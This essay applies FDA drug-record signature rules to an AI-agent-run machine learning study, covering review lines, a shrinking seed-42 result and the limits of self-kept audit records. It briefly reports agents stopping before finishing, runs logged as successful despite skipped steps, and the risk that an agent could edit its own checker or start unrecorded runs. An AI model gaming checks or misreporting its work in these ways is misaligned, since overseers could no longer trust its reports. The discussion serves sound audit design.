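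A drug company's master production record, which contains the instructions for making a product, serves much the same purpose as a specification but needs two signatures. Under section 211.186(a) (eCFR), one person prepares and signs it, and a second person independently checks and signs it. If an agent drafts a specification and one researcher approves it, only one person has thought about it.

No researcher could sign as the performer, because agents ran the experiments. A researcher can't sign "for" an agent either. Drug manufacturers faced the same question when they asked FDA how to identify the "person" who performed a step if it was a computer. FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1987) accepted computer control in place of a named person if the firm documented the program's checks and performance, validated the program, and recorded specific checks of the first step,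 any branching steps and the last step. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records*, requires the record to identify the person who checked any significant step that automated equipment performed.

A researcher can borrow both ideas by naming the agents as performers and herself as the person who checked. If she has little time, it is sensible to check at FDA's three points: the launch, any change of plan, and the end. In their account of the collaboration, Tian and colleagues don't give the agents' model or version, or say whether any person checked a run this way.

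She should also be careful about what "finished" means. In the system that *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes, a run ends only when an outside program records its final status, because agents often stop before they have met the requirements. But an outside status can also be misleading, as *Loop Engineering* (2026), a study of how software projects use agents that run repeatedly, found that some automated runs logged as successful had skipped the agent's step. A saved model and a test score for each of the eight runs would be better evidence that the training took place.

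**Recorded.** Nobody needs to sign as the recorder of the run records, because software writes each one before the run gets its processors. Each record includes the code version, any unsaved code changes, the full settings, and the hashes of the data and software environment. This is better than the loop in Zimmer and colleagues' project, where the agent saved its code only after it knew the result.

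A person can still check that these are the right records. In 2008 a commenter told FDA that nobody should have to sign when a computer issues an electronic batch record. The agency replied, in the rule published on GovInfo, that a person must verify that the system issued the correct records and that they are still accurate and complete. Counting eight records for eight configurations is a small part of that verification. The comments on the issues are a separate matter, because both researchers and agents could write them and the paper doesn't specify whether the agents had their own accounts.

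The **reviewed** line has the largest gap. The checker read the run records, but Tian and colleagues don't say whether any person did. There were only eight records, so somebody could have opened them all in an afternoon. If five of the whole project's 482 records were bad, a random sample of 60 would miss all five about half the time.

The checker also covers less than the word "reviewed" suggests. FDA added a note to its 1987 policy that a computer's check should examine the same conditions a human would look for. A person reviewing a training run would check the settings, whether the loss fell smoothly and whether the final score was plausible. The checker compares only settings, code versions and hashes, so "no deviation" doesn't mean that anyone or anything looked at the results.

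Agents also reviewed the code. The reviewing agent worked in a fresh session that received only the change, and compared it with the specification. It never read the first agent's explanations, so its check was more independent than most of the Sydney nurses' checks. But it was still one agent checking another, so a researcher should list it as a check by an AI agent and keep it off her own review line.

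**Witnessed.** The paper mentions no witness, so this line should stay blank. That is acceptable, since FDA doesn't expect anyone to watch every step of an automated process in a drug factory either.

If the laboratory wanted a witness, a colleague could easily watch a run resume from a saved checkpoint and compare the next few losses with the original log. A checkpoint holds everything a run needs to continue, including the state of its random number generator. In a test on 22 October, Tian and colleagues' program ran four steps, stopped, resumed and ran four more, and ended with exactly the same numbers as an uninterrupted run of eight. The colleague would sign for that day's demonstration, which would be good evidence that the checkpoint and the log belong together.

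**Approved.** A researcher could sign for the specification, and also for the merge, because configurations are protected and, according to the paper, the researchers instructed the merge. The paper doesn't identify who carried it out, so "I instructed the merge" is safer than "I merged". The researchers didn't have to approve the launch, because one approval covered all runs within budget, as one approval covered the twenty injections in Toronto.

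Concluding the study needs its own line and date, because whoever concluded it had seen the results. An honest line might read, "I concluded this study after reading its results, which came from one seed per model."

**Responsible.** Any researcher who has access to the files and intends to keep that access could sign this line. The paper has seven authors and names one as corresponding author, but that role doesn't quite commit the person to answering for the runs. The first author did the work during an internship, and interns leave, so the laboratory would do better to choose someone who will still be able to open the files in two years.

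### A prediction that held, and a gain that shrank

The first registered prediction concerned residual scaling, which halves what some layers add to the signal passing through the network. The researchers tried it on a standard, unlooped model with the AdamW optimiser. They measured loss, where lower is better, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The baseline loss was about 1 bit per byte, so one unit is roughly 0.1 per cent of the baseline.

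They predicted that scaling would lower the loss by more than 2 units. It lowered it by 4.0, so the prediction held. Later they trained both models again with two more random seeds:

| Seed | Baseline loss | Loss with scaling | Change, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.9995 | 0.9955 | −4.0 |
| 43 | 0.9971 | 0.9966 | −0.5 |
| 44 | 0.9959 | 0.9962 | +0.3 |
| Average | 0.9975 | 0.9961 | −1.4 |

To decide whether an average difference is larger than chance would produce, Tian and colleagues compare it with two standard errors. Under AdamW, the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed is 1.31 units, so for three seeds per model the limit is

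$$2\sqrt{\frac{1.31^2}{3} + \frac{1.31^2}{3}} \approx 2.1.$$

The gain of 1.4 is below this, so they call it "within noise". Scaling may still help this model a little, but these six runs can't show that it does.

Half of the original gain came from an unlucky baseline run. With seed 42, the baseline's loss was 2.0 units worse than its average over three seeds, and the scaled model's was 0.6 units better than its own. Together these differences account for the gain's entire fall from 4.0 to 1.4.

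Every signature on the form would still have been true after the gain shrank. Someone approved the specification before the runs, the agents ran what it described, and the settings matched. The sentence "the prediction held at seed 42, by the registered threshold" is also still true. But a reader who took the signatures to mean that residual scaling improves this model by 4 units would have been misled, although nobody had signed for that claim.

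Training the models again changed the picture, but a more careful threshold wouldn't have. The 2-unit threshold was somewhat out of date because it came from the differences between seeds in an earlier version of the code. By the later measurements, two single runs under AdamW have to differ by 3.7 units before the difference counts as beyond noise. The original gain of 4.0 would have passed that test as well.

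The same unlucky run affected other predictions. The day after the study began, the researchers registered a prediction that the effect of residual scaling on the network's starting values would, by itself, change the baseline's loss by less than 2 units. With seed 42 the change was 2.3, so they recorded the prediction as failed, but against the baseline's average over three seeds the change is only 0.3. A third prediction, about the learning rate, held with a gain of 2.9, which shrinks to 0.8 in the same comparison. An accurate record therefore contains two successes that look doubtful and one failed prediction that was probably correct.

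If a drug batch shows an unexplained discrepancy, section 211.192 in eCFR requires the investigation to cover other batches that may be associated with it. The equivalent in a machine learning laboratory would be to reconsider every result that relied on the doubtful baseline. Tian and colleagues did this for the registered predictions about residual scaling, and printed the original verdict beside the later one. Only nine of their models have more than one seed, as they acknowledge, and every other result comes from seed 42.

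They also changed their measure of noise. They had registered a single figure for both optimisers, but switched to a separate figure for each because the runs varied about twice as much under AdamW as under Muon. The change reversed a few verdicts. For example, under Muon, one extra pass through the middle layers beat a deeper network that used the same compute by 1.1 units, which is within noise by the registered rule but beyond it by the new one. The new rule seems better founded, and the paper shows both verdicts. But a researcher who signed the specification signed for the old rule, so the change needs its own line: "Noise measure changed after the results, because the two optimisers differ."

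### When the authors keep their own record

Tian and colleagues designed the checker, ran the project and released the record themselves. They openly reported failed predictions and shrinking gains, which is reassuring, but a sceptic would still be relying on the people who made the claims. They call the collaboration auditable, but the paper reports no outside audit.

An auditor would probably begin with runs that have no record. Tian and colleagues write that every run leaves one, but the launch program creates the records, so the checker would miss a training run that an agent started some other way, even though it can find a model without a run. Finding unrecorded runs would require comparing the 482 records with the cluster's own list of jobs, and the paper doesn't mention such a comparison.

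The auditor would then want to know who can change the software. The agents wrote code for the project, and the protected list covers "the rules themselves", but it isn't clear whether that includes the checker and the launch program. If an agent could edit the checker, a result of "no deviation" would be no more reliable than the agent's own report. Tian and colleagues also write that nobody can change a run's recorded parameters afterwards, but they don't explain what prevents it. They don't control GitHub's dates, but a repository's owners can edit or delete an issue. As with the notebook pages in Hahn v. Wong, the date on an issue shows only that the issue existed then.

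Outsiders can check some of the results without trusting any of this. The project released 17 trained models, including the baseline from seed 42, so anyone with suitable hardware can remeasure its loss. The scaled model that seemed to gain 4.0 units wasn't released, so an outsider would have to train it again from the released code to check that number, and training took 42 GPU hours the first time. The issues are in Chinese, and a reviewer who reads them in machine translation should say so beside her signature.

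This laboratory keeps much better records than most, and these doubts would lead to small changes in the form. The review line could add "The project's own checker", and the line about records "I did not compare them with the cluster's job list".

### Taking away the specification or the run records

Suppose the researchers had typed a question into a chat window on 3 November and the agents had worked out the rest. The launch program would still have written its eight records, but there would be no specification.

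The checker would then have nothing to compare the runs with. It could still report that two runs had different learning rates, but not whether anyone had intended the difference. Nobody could show that the threshold for the first prediction had been set at 2 units before the result came in at 4.0. If a researcher wrote the specification afterwards from the run records, it would match the runs because she had copied their settings. She could honestly include it only under a line such as "Description of the runs, written on 10 November from the run records".

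Suppose instead that the specification exists but the agent keeps all the records. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* describes a real arrangement of this kind, in which the research agent keeps an append-only record in its own directory. This record is more thorough than the notes most human researchers keep. It contains the plans, a timeline, each claim with its evidence, and every call to a language model, with the request, the response and the cost.

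A single command regenerates the study's numbers, tables and figures from that record without calling a model again. If a reviewer runs it and everything matches, she has confirmed the arithmetic, but not that the saved responses came from a model, because the agent saved them. She could sign "I rebuilt the tables from the agent's saved responses." To check where the responses came from, she could repeat some of the calls, or compare the number of calls and their cost with the model provider's bill.

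The two changes would affect the form for the 3 November study in different places:

| Line | No specification | No independent run records |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | Can't sign | Can sign for the plan, but can't show that it came before the runs |
| Performed | Can still name the agents and check that the runs finished | "The agent reports that it ran eight runs" |
| Recorded | Unchanged | "The agent wrote the records" |
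| Reviewed | Can compare the report with the records, but not the runs with a plan | Can check only whether the agent's files agree with each other |
| Witnessed | Can witness a rerun | Can witness a rerun |
| Approved | Can sign for a budget, but not for a plan | Can sign for the plan, and for release only if the missing records are mentioned |
| Responsible | Can sign | Can promise to correct or withdraw the study, but not to establish what happened |

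The missing specification weakens the lines about the plan most, and the run records can't make up for it. The researcher can still find out what the agents did, so she can answer most questions about the work. If the independent records are missing instead, she may know exactly what she asked for but have no reliable way to tell whether she got it. The agents could still run the checker and send her its output, but "no deviation" would then mean only that the agents' records agreed with the plan they were given.
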